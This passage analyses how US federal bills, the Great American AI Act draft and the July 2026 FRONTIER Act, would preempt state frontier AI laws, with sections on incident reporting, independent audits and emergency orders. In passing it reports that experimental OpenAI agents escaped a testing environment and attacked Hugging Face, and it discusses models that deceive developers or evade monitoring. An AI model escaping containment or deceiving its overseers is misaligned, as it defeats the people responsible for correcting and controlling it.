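Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft, differs from these bare bans because it includes federal protections for children. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) calls it the clearest example of how Congress could turn the White House's ideas into a statute. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had abandoned her own five-year compromise in 2025 because she wanted federal protections for children and online privacy first. According to Kraus, her draft would create a duty of care for chatbot developers, bar minors from using AI companions, and preserve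 stronger state child safety laws. Those duties could replace state rules on chatbots but not SB 53, because a chatbot can be safe for children even if its developer is careless about the theft of model weights or the risk of bioweapons.

Preemption without federal duties has since lost support in Congress. An ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, while a budget bill needs only a simple majority. Bullock predicted in November 2025 that any new moratorium would need to include real federal policy to win enough Democratic votes. The Great American AI Act of June 2026 was the first serious draft to do this for frontier models, pairing three years of preemption with duties for large developers, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

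### What would still bind a frontier developer

Suppose Congress had banned state AI laws without adding federal safety rules, and shortly afterward thieves stole a model's weights from the hypothetical developer with $800 million in revenue and used the model to attack a hospital, injuring a patient. All the state reporting deadlines would no longer apply, but several other kinds of obligation would remain.

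The first is the company's own safety framework, which the company could keep on its website but could also weaken or delete without giving a reason. If it had signed the White House accord, its pledges would still stand, but there would be no penalty for breaking them. Consumer protection law would give the framework some force, because regulators can sue a company that misleads its customers. Deception is harder to prove than a violation of SB 53, under which California only has to show that a developer didn't follow its framework.

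The injured patient could sue for negligence, but she would have to show that the developer had failed to take reasonable care of the weights and that this failure caused her injury, even though criminals acted in between. Much of the evidence would be inside the company. Lawsuits would also be a poor deterrent against the worst outcomes. The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in property damage, which is more than this developer earns in a year, so the developer might never pay for most of the harm it caused.

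State attorneys general could also use broader laws, as California did when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The White House recommendations would probably allow such a case. Under the Blackburn–Cruz compromise, OpenAI could have argued that applying unfair competition or nuisance law to its models was an undue burden. Senator Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, warned in *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* that technology companies would use the burden test this way against lawsuits over harm to children.

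Securities law might require faster reports than the state laws do. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires public companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The rule could cover a theft of model weights that injured nobody, which none of the three state laws would. But it doesn't apply to privately held companies, and a danger to the public isn't always important to investors. Federal contracts can also require security measures and incident reports, but only from companies that sell to the government, and usually only for the systems used in the contract.

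The most demanding remaining rules would be those in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models against theft, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or $24 million for this developer, compared with $1 million per violation in California. These duties apply only if the company offers the model in the EU, and California's emergency managers would have no right to see the incident reports.

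### Whether existing law is enough

Supporters of a light federal approach think these remaining laws, along with industry standards, deal with AI better than new rules imposed in advance would. The White House wants to rely on existing regulators with expertise in their sectors and on "industry-led standards". The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, welcomed the White House's recommendations because it wants a federal framework that "avoids ex ante heavy-handed regulation" and replaces the patchwork of state laws. Haykel criticizes the moratorium but accepts that preemption could spare smaller companies high compliance costs and legal confusion.

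The cost argument is a weak reason to override SB 53 or RAISE, because their main duties fall on a handful of very large companies. A better argument for a ban is that the state laws set no minimum level of safety, so overriding them would not directly allow developers to build anything they can't build now. A company that takes safety seriously would probably keep its current safety practices.

Under such a ban, nearly all the remaining American law would apply after harm has occurred. Lawsuits require an injured person or a discovered violation. Existing regulators mostly oversee particular uses of AI, such as medical devices, and have no general responsibility for how a company trains or secures a frontier model. Incident reports under the state laws also usually come after harm, but those laws require frameworks and summaries on internal use beforehand, and no general American law requires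 either document.

Alvarez adds that ten years is a very long time to suspend state authority over AI, because large language models did not exist a decade before the moratorium. Congress could have passed frontier rules at any point during the moratorium, and supporters could fairly say that it would only have kept the states out while Congress did so. But developers already exempt from state rules nationwide would have had much less reason to help Congress write federal ones.

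## The Great American AI Act's ban on state laws about model development

The Great American AI Act would override far fewer state laws than the 2025 moratorium, and for three years instead of ten. Its sponsors also offered federal duties for frontier developers in exchange. The June 2026 draft would almost certainly end SB 53's central duty to publish and follow a safety framework. Some of the California law's other duties might survive, although Trahan's office described the act as replacing SB 53 as a whole.

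### The clause, its definitions and its exemptions

The ban is a single sentence in section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. No state or local government may "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The ban would therefore apply to existing laws as well as new ones.

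The Act defines a model as a set of weights that a machine-learning process has calculated from training data. It defines development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model meets safety thresholds for deployment. The definitions include no computing threshold, so the ban would cover state rules on how a bank trains its fraud detector as well as rules on frontier models.

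The draft exempts generally applicable laws and common-law claims such as negligence. It also exempts laws on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model, including the offering or use of products built on it. States could also keep or pass laws that support the powers the act gives them, such as the power to help enforce the federal rules.

These exemptions protect state laws only from section 121. The federal duties for developers are in other sections, and a company could argue that a state rule obstructs those duties even if section 121 allows it. The Supreme Court used this reasoning to block the airbag lawsuits that an express preemption clause had spared. The draft's findings, which call for "uniform Federal oversight" of model development, would help the company's case.

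### How SB 53's duties would fare

The framework duty is the easiest to classify. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers to describe how they test models for dangerous capabilities and use the results in deciding whether to deploy them. The draft's definition of development includes almost the same activities. California could argue that it regulates documents, not development, but SB 53 also requires developers to follow their frameworks. A few of the ten required topics, such as incident response, partly concern released models, but a court would have to treat parts of a single document differently to preserve those requirements. Illinois's audit requirement would probably be preempted too, since much of an auditor's job is to check compliance with the framework.

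The transparency report is a closer case. Developers publish it before or at release, so publication arguably happens "upon" deployment. Its basic facts, such as supported languages and intended uses, describe a product offered to the public. California has a weaker argument for requiring large developers to add summaries of their risk assessments. Those assessments are mostly development work, and under SB 53 the summaries need to cover only assessments conducted under the developers' frameworks, which California could no longer require developers to have.

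California would have its best chance of defending the requirement to report incidents that happen after release. If thieves steal the weights of a released model and use it to attack a hospital, the theft, the attack and the report all come after deployment. It is less clear whether the ban would cover reports of incidents before release. Suppose an experimental model escaped during a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face, and the model injured someone. The escape would have happened during development, but the draft defines development as acts "performed or directed by a developer", and OpenAI didn't direct the attack on Hugging Face. California could therefore argue that such an incident isn't part of development. A company could answer that a state that demands reports on failed tests is regulating testing.

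Whether California could still require the summaries on internal use depends on how the act defines deployment. For the act's federal duties, a developer deploys a model by making it available to "a third party". Section 121 has its own definition, which requires only that the developer make the model "available for use, copying, or combination with other software". Under that definition, a company that lets its own engineers use a new model has arguably deployed it, in which case California could keep asking about the risks.

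Courts often assume that Congress meant something by such a difference. But this reading would allow more state regulation than the sponsors could have wanted. If a model counted as deployed once employees started using it, much of the later safety testing would come after deployment, and states could regulate that testing too. A court could reasonably decide either way.

The draft would preempt at least part of the registration rules in New York and Illinois. Both states ban developing or deploying a model without a current filing. The ban on development explicitly regulates what the draft puts off limits to states, but the ban on deployment might survive. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft has no federal registry to replace the state rules.

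### The state laws Trahan's office expected to lose and keep

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* sorts state laws into those the act would "federalize", preempt and preserve. It puts SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in the first group because the draft would turn their transparency, audit and whistleblower provisions into national standards. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and help enforce the federal rules.

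Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* points out that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. In both cases the state could no longer enforce its own version. A court would give the bill's text more weight than a summary from one sponsor's office, so California could still defend its incident reporting rule.

The office named two California laws that the act would preempt. One is AB 2013, which requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. The draft would limit detailed reporting to frontier developers and exempt startups and open-source projects. The other is part of SB 942, which requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their products generate. In its place, a federal standards agency would write voluntary guidelines.

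Both examples suggest that Trahan's office reads the clause fairly broadly. AB 2013 requires developers to describe their training data but doesn't control which data they use. If that counts as regulating development, then so does SB 53's requirement that developers summarize their risk tests. The watermarking law is even further from regulating development, since it concerns what a released product generates.

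According to the office, states would keep their laws on using and offering AI products, and product liability claims. They would also keep general laws on civil rights, workplaces, copyright, child sexual abuse material and consumer privacy. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the preempted laws as "specifically targeting" model development, a phrase that also appears in the bill's findings.

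### Whether a court would look at a law's wording or its effects

Lawyers disagree about how many other state laws the ban would reach, because "specifically regulating" is ambiguous. A court could apply a facial test, based on what a state law names, or a functional test, based on what the law makes developers do. Suppose a state requires that chatbots never encourage children to harm themselves. The law doesn't mention training, so it would survive a facial test, but the ban would reach it under a functional test if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

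Bullock's example of a facial test is the CAN-SPAM Act, a federal law on spam email. Under *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, the act overrides state laws that "expressly regulate" the use of email to send commercial messages, except for bans on deception. Bullock thinks the AI draft's word, "specifically", is broader than "expressly", so courts would probably apply a functional test to the draft.

The comparison also gives some support to a narrower reading. CAN-SPAM separately protects state laws that are "not specific to electronic mail", such as trespass and contract law. There, "specific" distinguishes laws about email from general laws. If the AI draft uses the word the same way, its ban might cover only laws that are plainly about model development.

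Bullock's main example of a functional test is the Supreme Court's slaughterhouse case. California banned slaughterhouses from buying, butchering or selling animals that could not walk, and required workers to euthanize them immediately. Federal rules let slaughterhouses process some pigs that could not walk if an inspector approved. Federal law also barred states from adding requirements for a slaughterhouse's "premises, facilities and operations".

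The Humane Society argued that the sales ban, at least, was outside that clause, because a company sells meat only after its slaughterhouse operations have ended. Justice Kagan (2012), writing for the Court in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, rejected this argument and said the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" to run their operations as the rest of California's law required. If the clause did not cover such bans, she reasoned, a state could impose any rule it liked on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that broke it.

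The case is a warning to states that might relabel a rule on training as a rule on sales, but it doesn't settle how courts would read the AI draft. The meat clause was broader, as Bullock acknowledges. Kagan also expressed no view on state bans on slaughtering horses, which she said worked "at a remove" from the activities that federal law most directly governed. And the meat law lacked an exemption for everything that happens upon or after a sale.

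Whether the draft would preempt a law like New York's abandoned ban on releasing dangerous models could depend on whether courts apply a facial test, which looks at the law's text, or consider its practical effects. The ban's text covered deployment, which the draft exempts, but it would have pressed developers to train and test their models differently, much as California's sales ban pressed slaughterhouses to change their operations. Under a facial test, a state could therefore lose a mild requirement that developers publish a framework and replace it with a much stricter ban on release.

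### The other state laws in dispute

Besides the frontier laws and Colorado's SB 189, Bullock expects the ban to override AB 2013, some California privacy rules on automated decisions, and parts of a Texas law called TRAIGA. The Texas law prohibits developing an AI system that poses as a child while describing sexual conduct, or developing one with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. Bullock is less sure about child safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, but he thinks they would be at risk if companies could realistically comply only through training.

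*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a newsletter reply to Bullock, says he repeatedly leaves out the word "model". The draft would preempt laws on developing AI models, while most state laws regulate AI systems, the products that companies build on models. On this view, the draft would leave most of SB 189 and all of Idaho's law intact. A chatbot company can meet Idaho's requirements with content filters, account settings and a procedure for responding to suicidal users, without retraining a model. The reply concedes that parts of AB 2013 and one of the California privacy rules arguably regulate model development.

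The reply is persuasive about Idaho, whose law also says it does not make a model's developer liable for violations by another company's chatbot. It is less convincing about Texas. The state's attorney general cannot seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed, as the reply points out, but could wait for deployment and then seek them for what the developer did earlier.

The reply also understates how common model development is under the draft. The ban covers any machine-learned model and treats anyone who fine-tunes one as a developer, not just the few companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a frontier model. A small vendor that trains its own résumé-ranking model would count as a developer. State rules on how that vendor trains and tests the model would be at risk, even if rules on how employers use it were safe.

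Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigned against the draft, reads the ban most broadly. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that state laws on children's safety, civil rights, labor and artists' likenesses all apply to model development, because only the developer can fix a biased or dangerous model. That overstates the problem for chatbots, because a company can do a lot with filters and product design. The draft would also leave general civil rights and labor laws in place.

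ARI makes a better point about evidence. After an AI system causes harm, the records of how its developer trained and tested the model may be the only way to find out what went wrong. A state could probably no longer require developers to keep such records, so an injured person who sued could use them only if the company had chosen to keep them.

American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the draft as largely preserving state authority over deployment and consumer applications. That is probably right about existing laws. Bullock worries more about laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when more capable models may make stricter rules politically possible. The sponsors could settle much of this dispute by listing the state duties they want to preempt.

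### The federal duties offered in exchange

The draft copies duties from the state laws and adds federal rulemaking and a far more demanding audit system. It is stronger than the state laws on most points, but it would let developers withhold more information.

| Point | State frontier laws | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Any frontier developer, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Only those above $50 million in revenue, with heavier duties above $500 million |
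| Safety framework | Large developers describe their practices; no state sets a minimum standard | Nearly the same topics, but the Commerce Department could set minimum standards |
| Reportable incidents | Theft of weights or loss of control that injures someone; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Unauthorized access to weights, loss of control or failed safeguards, even if nobody is hurt |
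| Reporting deadline | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days |
| Risks from internal use | Large developers send regular summaries to the state | CAISI must set up a way to report, but developers need not use it |
| False statements | Covers statements about catastrophic risk wherever the developer makes them | Covers knowing falsehoods in transparency reports |
| Independent audits | Yearly, in Illinois only, from 2028 | Every six months, starting within a year of enactment |
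| Largest fine | $1 million per violation; $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |

The $50 million revenue floor would exempt some developers from all of these duties. A well-funded startup with little revenue could train a model as powerful as any on the market and have no federal duty to publish a transparency report or disclose a theft. California's rules for such a company might also be preempted. But the draft is stricter than the states for developers with revenue between $50 million and $500 million, because it would fine them for failing to publish reports or disclose incidents.

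The draft's definition of an incident doesn't require an injury, so the hypothetical developer would have to report the theft of its weights to CAISI by March 16, 2027, assuming the act was in force and the reporting system was running. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face as a loss of control if the experimental models were above the computing threshold.

The draft's omission of models that deceive their developers may not matter much, since a model that evaded monitoring through deception would often have defeated a safeguard, which the draft does cover. Over-reporting seems a more likely problem. Every successful jailbreak is arguably a "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", so CAISI could receive thousands of trivial reports unless the Commerce Department narrowed the term. The draft also drops the states' general category for catastrophic harm,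 so a developer that never installed any safeguards might claim that it had no failure to report.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" would become somewhat broader. The draft no longer requires all the deaths or damage to come from a single incident, so a model that committed thousands of small thefts without human oversight could reach the $1 billion threshold.

The federal fines could be much larger than the states'. If the hypothetical developer reported the theft 30 days late, the federal fine could reach $30 million, compared with at most $1 million in California. The draft caps fines for a continuing violation at $1 million a day, but the cap applies to each violation separately, so several violations on one day could each bring a fine. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the federal penalties may be less strict because the state laws have no such daily cap. But New York and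 Illinois would be harsher mainly on a repeat offender whose violation lasted a single day. Under the draft, courts could also order a developer to comply.

The Commerce Department could use the draft's rulemaking power to turn a disclosure law into something closer to safety regulation. It could set the "minimum quality" of frameworks and reports, and write rules on the thresholds and methods that developers use to assess and reduce catastrophic risk. ARI objects that the draft contains "no substantive requirements for model safety", which fairly describes the statute's own transparency rules but ignores what the department could add. Most of this power is optional, however, so the department could also add nothing.

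CAISI would run the system with an authorized budget of $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. That is nearly seven times the agency's current $15 million, though Trahan's office calls it an order of magnitude more. CAISI could also charge fees to auditors and large developers, and the Commerce Department could pay its technical experts more than normal federal salaries.

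### Audits by independent verification organizations

The draft's audits would go well beyond those in Illinois. Every large frontier developer would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by CAISI. To get a license, an auditor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for testing a developer's safeguards. CAISI would have to approve every part of the plan.

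Unlike an Illinois auditor, an IVO would have to judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough, as well as whether the developer had complied. Under the draft's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This principle is sensible but very hard to apply, because an auditor might have to weigh future medical discoveries against a small chance of a pandemic. The draft leaves the method to the auditor's plan and CAISI's rules.

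Within 30 days of an audit, the developer would have to send CAISI the main findings, its response, and the auditor's signed opinion on whether that response was adequate. If new information later undermined a favorable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it, and the developer would then have seven days to respond. An IVO that found a violation posing an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the federal attorney general within a week. CAISI could order extra audits, for example after a serious incident.

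The public would see less of these audits than of those in Illinois. Individual reports would go to CAISI and to any state attorney general who opted in, and people could not obtain them through federal records requests. CAISI would publish only aggregate findings. Even so, the industry group NetChoice told Roll Call that the "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk.

Developers would still choose their own IVOs, so IVOs would still have an incentive to audit leniently. CAISI would have to revoke the license of an IVO whose approved models turned out not to be safe enough. But the draft would shield licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had audited. People could sue only over death or serious injury, and only by proving willful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. This would override state negligence law for auditors,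 even though section 121 generally preserves common-law claims.

A harsh audit might also change very little. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that the draft relies on private audits and gives no federal agency a veto over a model's release. Bullock points out that the draft also doesn't clearly penalize a developer for ignoring an auditor's recommendations. It requires developers to describe the corrective actions they have taken, "if any", which suggests that some are expected to take none. A developer could be fined for refusing to hire an IVO or blocking its access to records, but perhaps not for continuing to run a model that the IVO had judged too dangerous. According to Bullock, Trahan's office has signaled that it might fix this in a later version.

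## The July 2026 FRONTIER Act's ban on state transparency, audit and incident rules

The July FRONTIER Act lists three kinds of duty that states could not place on developers: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The June draft would instead have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, which left lawyers arguing about what counts as development. Under the July bill, the federal government would impose all three duties itself, so the bill comes close to one-to-one preemption. But one word in the ban makes it unclear whether the bill would end the existing frontier laws or only stop states from adding to them.

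Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, and the House referred it to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

### The three functions in section 9

Section 9 of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) calls each of the three functions a "Covered Subject Area":

- **Transparency** covers what a developer discloses to a state or the public about how it manages and tests for catastrophic risks. It also covers facts about a model that bear on those risks.
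- **Auditing and verification** covers outside assessments of how a developer handles catastrophic risks. It includes any registration or approval that a state requires for developing or releasing a model, if the requirement relates to those risks.
- **Incident reporting** covers reports to a government about safety or security incidents involving an AI model, such as stolen weights or a loss of control.

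No state or local government could "adopt or enforce" a law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in any of these areas.

The FRONTIER Act's list of banned state rules covers most of what the state frontier laws require. Frameworks, transparency reports and summaries on internal use are disclosures about catastrophic risk. Illinois's audits fall under the second heading, and the registration rules in New York and Illinois probably do too. California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data, would probably survive because it isn't about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office had expected the June draft to override it.

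States could also keep or create duties that are not on the list, such as whistleblower protections or a ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one New York dropped from the RAISE Act. Such a ban requires no disclosure, audit or report, so section 9 would not clearly prevent it as long as the state didn't require anyone's approval before release. A company could still argue that the ban obstructed the federal system.

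The wording of the incident heading extends beyond frontier AI. The first two headings are limited to catastrophic risks, which the bill defines by reference to frontier models. The third covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and the bill counts anyone who builds, trains or owns a model as a developer. If a state required the maker of a diagnostic model to report errors that injured patients, the maker could argue that section 9 blocked the rule.

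Americans for Responsible Innovation may have had this in mind when it warned, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that drafting problems could extend the ban to safety laws for patients and consumers. The heading refers to "Frontier AI incident reporting", so a court might well reject the broad reading. Adding "frontier" to the clause itself would avoid the dispute.

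### Whether "new" obligations include existing ones

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 were law before the sponsors introduced the bill. Whether section 9 would override them depends on the meaning of "new", which the bill doesn't define.

On one reading, an obligation is new if a state frontier law created it, no matter when the state passed that law. The verb "enforce" supports this reading, since a state mainly enforces laws it already has. The exemptions also support it, because they protect a state's power to "adopt or enforce" general laws, and existing general laws would need no protection from a ban that applied only to future laws.

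The sponsors seem to have intended this result. A summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as "aimed at" statutes such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan promises developers "a single, clear national standard", which they would not have if three states kept their own rules.

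On the other reading, an obligation is new only if it did not exist when the federal act became law. This is the more ordinary meaning of "new", and courts try not to treat any word in a statute as useless. If Congress wanted to override every state duty in the three areas, it could have left the word out. The June draft also barred states from letting a law "continue in effect", but the July bill drops those words.

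| State rules | If the ban covers existing duties | If the ban covers only later duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California could not enforce its framework, transparency report and incident rules | The rules stay, but California could not add to them |
| RAISE Act | New York would lose the same rules | The act stays, but the ban could block further reporting duties from New York's new AI office |
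| SB 315 | Illinois would lose the same rules and its audits | Most of the act stays, but the audits are in doubt if Congress acts before they begin in 2028 |
| Frontier laws that other states pass later | Barred in the three areas | Barred in the three areas |

The Illinois audits are a hard case under the second reading because the legislature has already passed the requirement, but no developer has to hire an auditor until 2028. A company could argue that the duty is new when it begins, and Illinois could answer that it adopted the duty in 2026.

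"New" could also mean additional to the duties in the federal act. States could then keep rules that matched the federal ones, but not rules that went further. The Supreme Court has allowed matching state rules under some other preemption statutes.

The ordinary meaning of "new" favors California, but the rest of the section and the sponsors' stated purpose favor developers. Courts rely mainly on the text, which supports both readings, so neither side could be confident of winning. The sponsors could settle the matter by deleting "new" or by naming a date after which states could not add duties.

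### What states would keep, and the missing sunset

The bill expressly protects four kinds of state law. The first is generally applicable law that does not "target" AI developers, which should include the unfair competition and nuisance laws that California used to sue OpenAI. Just Security fairly criticized a similar exemption in the White House's proposals because general laws may not address AI's distinctive features, and a state that rewrites them to do so risks losing the exemption.

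The second exemption covers regulation of how businesses and individuals use AI systems, for example through consumer protection, civil rights or privacy law. It does not cover substantive duties on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release. Colorado's SB 189 requires developers to describe their training data, which might be such a duty. But that requirement concerns decisions such as hiring, not catastrophic risk, so section 9 would not bar it anyway. SB 189 is much safer under the bill than it was under the June draft.

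States could also keep laws protecting minors from harm caused by AI systems, including rules on sexual content, self-harm, age checks and parental controls. This exemption does not exclude duties on developers, so a state could apparently require a chatbot's developer to test it for conversations that encourage self-harm. States would still control their own purchase and use of AI.

The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, but section 9 has no end date. ARI objects that this would permanently restrict states. With an expiry date, states would automatically regain their powers if the federal system turned out to be weak, unless companies persuaded Congress to renew preemption. Under section 9, critics of the federal system would need to get a new law through Congress to restore those powers.

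A permanent ban lets developers plan around one set of rules, but it requires Congress to decide now what states may require of models that don't exist yet.

### Three tiers of federal duties

In exchange, the bill sets federal duties that increase with a developer's size. To enter a higher tier, a company must exceed both a revenue and a spending threshold, measured over the previous 36 months and including affiliates. Spending covers developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI. Companies in higher tiers must also meet the lower tiers' requirements.

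| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; register; report regularly on risks from internal use |
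| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire an independent verification organization (IVO) for ongoing assessment |

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run this system. The Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, a step the June draft made optional. It isn't clear how demanding the requirements would be, and Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as "narrow". The rules must address each topic in the framework section, but the Under Secretary could do that by specifying what a framework should describe, without limiting how much risk a developer may take.

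The incident rules would be stricter than the states' and the June draft's. Developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, including stolen weights or a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. The hypothetical developer that discovers a theft on March 1, 2027 would have to report it by March 4, if the reporting system was running. The bill also restores the states' category for models that deceive their developers, which the June draft left out.

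Representative Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, apparently referring to OpenAI's agents. She said this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill would have required OpenAI to report it if the models were above the computing threshold, but the report would have been confidential. The public would have seen only anonymized and combined information in a yearly report to Congress.

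The yearly compliance audit closely follows Illinois's, including the published summary and redacted report. The largest developers would also need an IVO to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. IVOs would report at least every six months, and developers would have to publish redacted versions of those reports. The June draft would have kept the IVO reports from the public.

### Which developers would owe less than under SB 53, and which more

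SB 53's heavier duties depend on revenue alone and apply above $500 million a year. The federal tiers depend mostly on spending, since $50 million over three years is a small sum for a company that can afford to train frontier models. Some developers would therefore move to a higher tier and others to a lower one.

| Example | Under SB 53 | Under the July bill |
|---|---|---|
| $800 million in yearly revenue, $700 million in AI spending over three years | Framework, internal-use summaries and basic duties | Basic duties only |
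| $100 million in yearly revenue, $2 billion in AI spending over three years | Basic duties, with no fines for breaking them | Framework, internal-use summaries, yearly audit, registration and basic duties, all with fines |
| $5 million in yearly revenue, $2 billion in AI spending over three years | Basic duties, with no fines | Basic duties, with fines |
| $10 billion in yearly revenue, $30 billion in AI spending over three years | Framework, internal-use summaries and basic duties | All of these, plus a yearly audit, registration and an IVO |

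The companies that Brookings expects SB 53 to cover, such as Google, Meta and OpenAI, would almost certainly have more duties under the FRONTIER Act. They spend far more than $1 billion on AI, and most or all of them should reach the top tier. Their maximum fines would also rise, because each day of a continuing violation would count separately and carry a fine of up to $1 million.

The developers with reduced obligations would be profitable companies that train a frontier model fairly cheaply. There may be few or none today, but falling computing costs should create more. If section 9 overrides existing laws, a company like the first in the table would not have to publish a safety framework under either state or federal law. The bill departs from one-to-one preemption here because the federal counterpart to California's framework duty doesn't apply to every company that California covers.

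The gap could also widen. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. If smaller or cheaper models proved dangerous, only Congress could extend the federal duties to their developers. Raising the spending threshold would free more companies from the framework duty, and states still couldn't impose one.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

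As in the June draft, IVOs would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill describes passing this test as achieving "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping to cause a pandemic that kills 5 million people, an average of 500 deaths a year. If an auditor expects the model's medical research to save 2,000 lives a year, the model passes the test. Now suppose a cheap safeguard would cut the risk by a factor of ten, to an average of 50 deaths a year. The test wouldn't require it, because the model has already passed. A rule that developers must reduce risk as far as is practical would require the safeguard, but the bill has no such rule.

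These numbers are invented, and real ones would be little better than guesses. The definition also doesn't specify whether to count benefits that a safer model could provide just as well. If a competitor's safer model could do the same medical research, releasing the riskier one would save far fewer than 2,000 additional lives. The Under Secretary could address some of these problems through the minimum standards the bill requires for IVO assessments.

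ARI's main objection to this part of the bill is that developers would decide for themselves whether to release a model. It argues that companies with a strong incentive to release risky systems should not be the ones to weigh the risks and benefits. ARI is right that nobody outside the company would have to approve a release. An IVO might not assess a new model until months after the public started using it, and the bill does not forbid a developer from releasing a model that fails that assessment.

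The objection, if anything, understates the problem for smaller developers. The benefit-risk test applies only to IVO assessments, so developers below the top tier would not have to meet or even consider it. They would follow the risk thresholds in their own frameworks, if they needed a framework at all. But the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois also leave release decisions to developers, so the bill would not remove a state safeguard on release.

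IVOs would at least have a reason to be candid. An IVO would normally lose its license if a model it had verified failed the test, but it could keep the license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. The developer would face no specific penalty for ignoring the recommendation, though the published report might embarrass it.

### Emergency orders

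The Secretary of Commerce could stop or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", whatever the developer's size. None of the three state laws includes a comparable power. An order could cover development, public release or a company's internal use, and would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
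2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order based on written findings.
4. The final order expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on current facts.

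Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Before an order became final, courts could hear only constitutional claims.

This process is much clearer than the one Anthropic faced in June, when it received the export-control letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Secretary would have to give reasons, notify Congress within three days and publish any final order, with redactions where necessary. But a company in Anthropic's position might still not get a court ruling in time, because a provisional order could last more than twice as long as the 18-day June restrictions before a court could review whether the evidence justified it.

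The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage a repeat of the June letter but might not prevent one, because an administration could claim to be acting mainly on other grounds, such as keeping technology from foreign militaries.

The word "imminent" may not limit the Secretary much either. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of disaster. On a literal reading, the Secretary could act whenever a model posed a material risk today, even if any disaster was probably years away.

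## Federal bills that leave stronger state laws in force

In November and December 2026, members of Congress put forward three proposals that would regulate frontier developers without overriding stronger state laws: Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act; the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy; and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. About eighteen months earlier, the House had voted to stop states from enforcing nearly all their AI laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the change "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

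All three proposals would do three things that SB 53 does not: create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

### Two ways to write a floor

Congress could write a federal floor in two ways, with quite different results for the state frontier laws.

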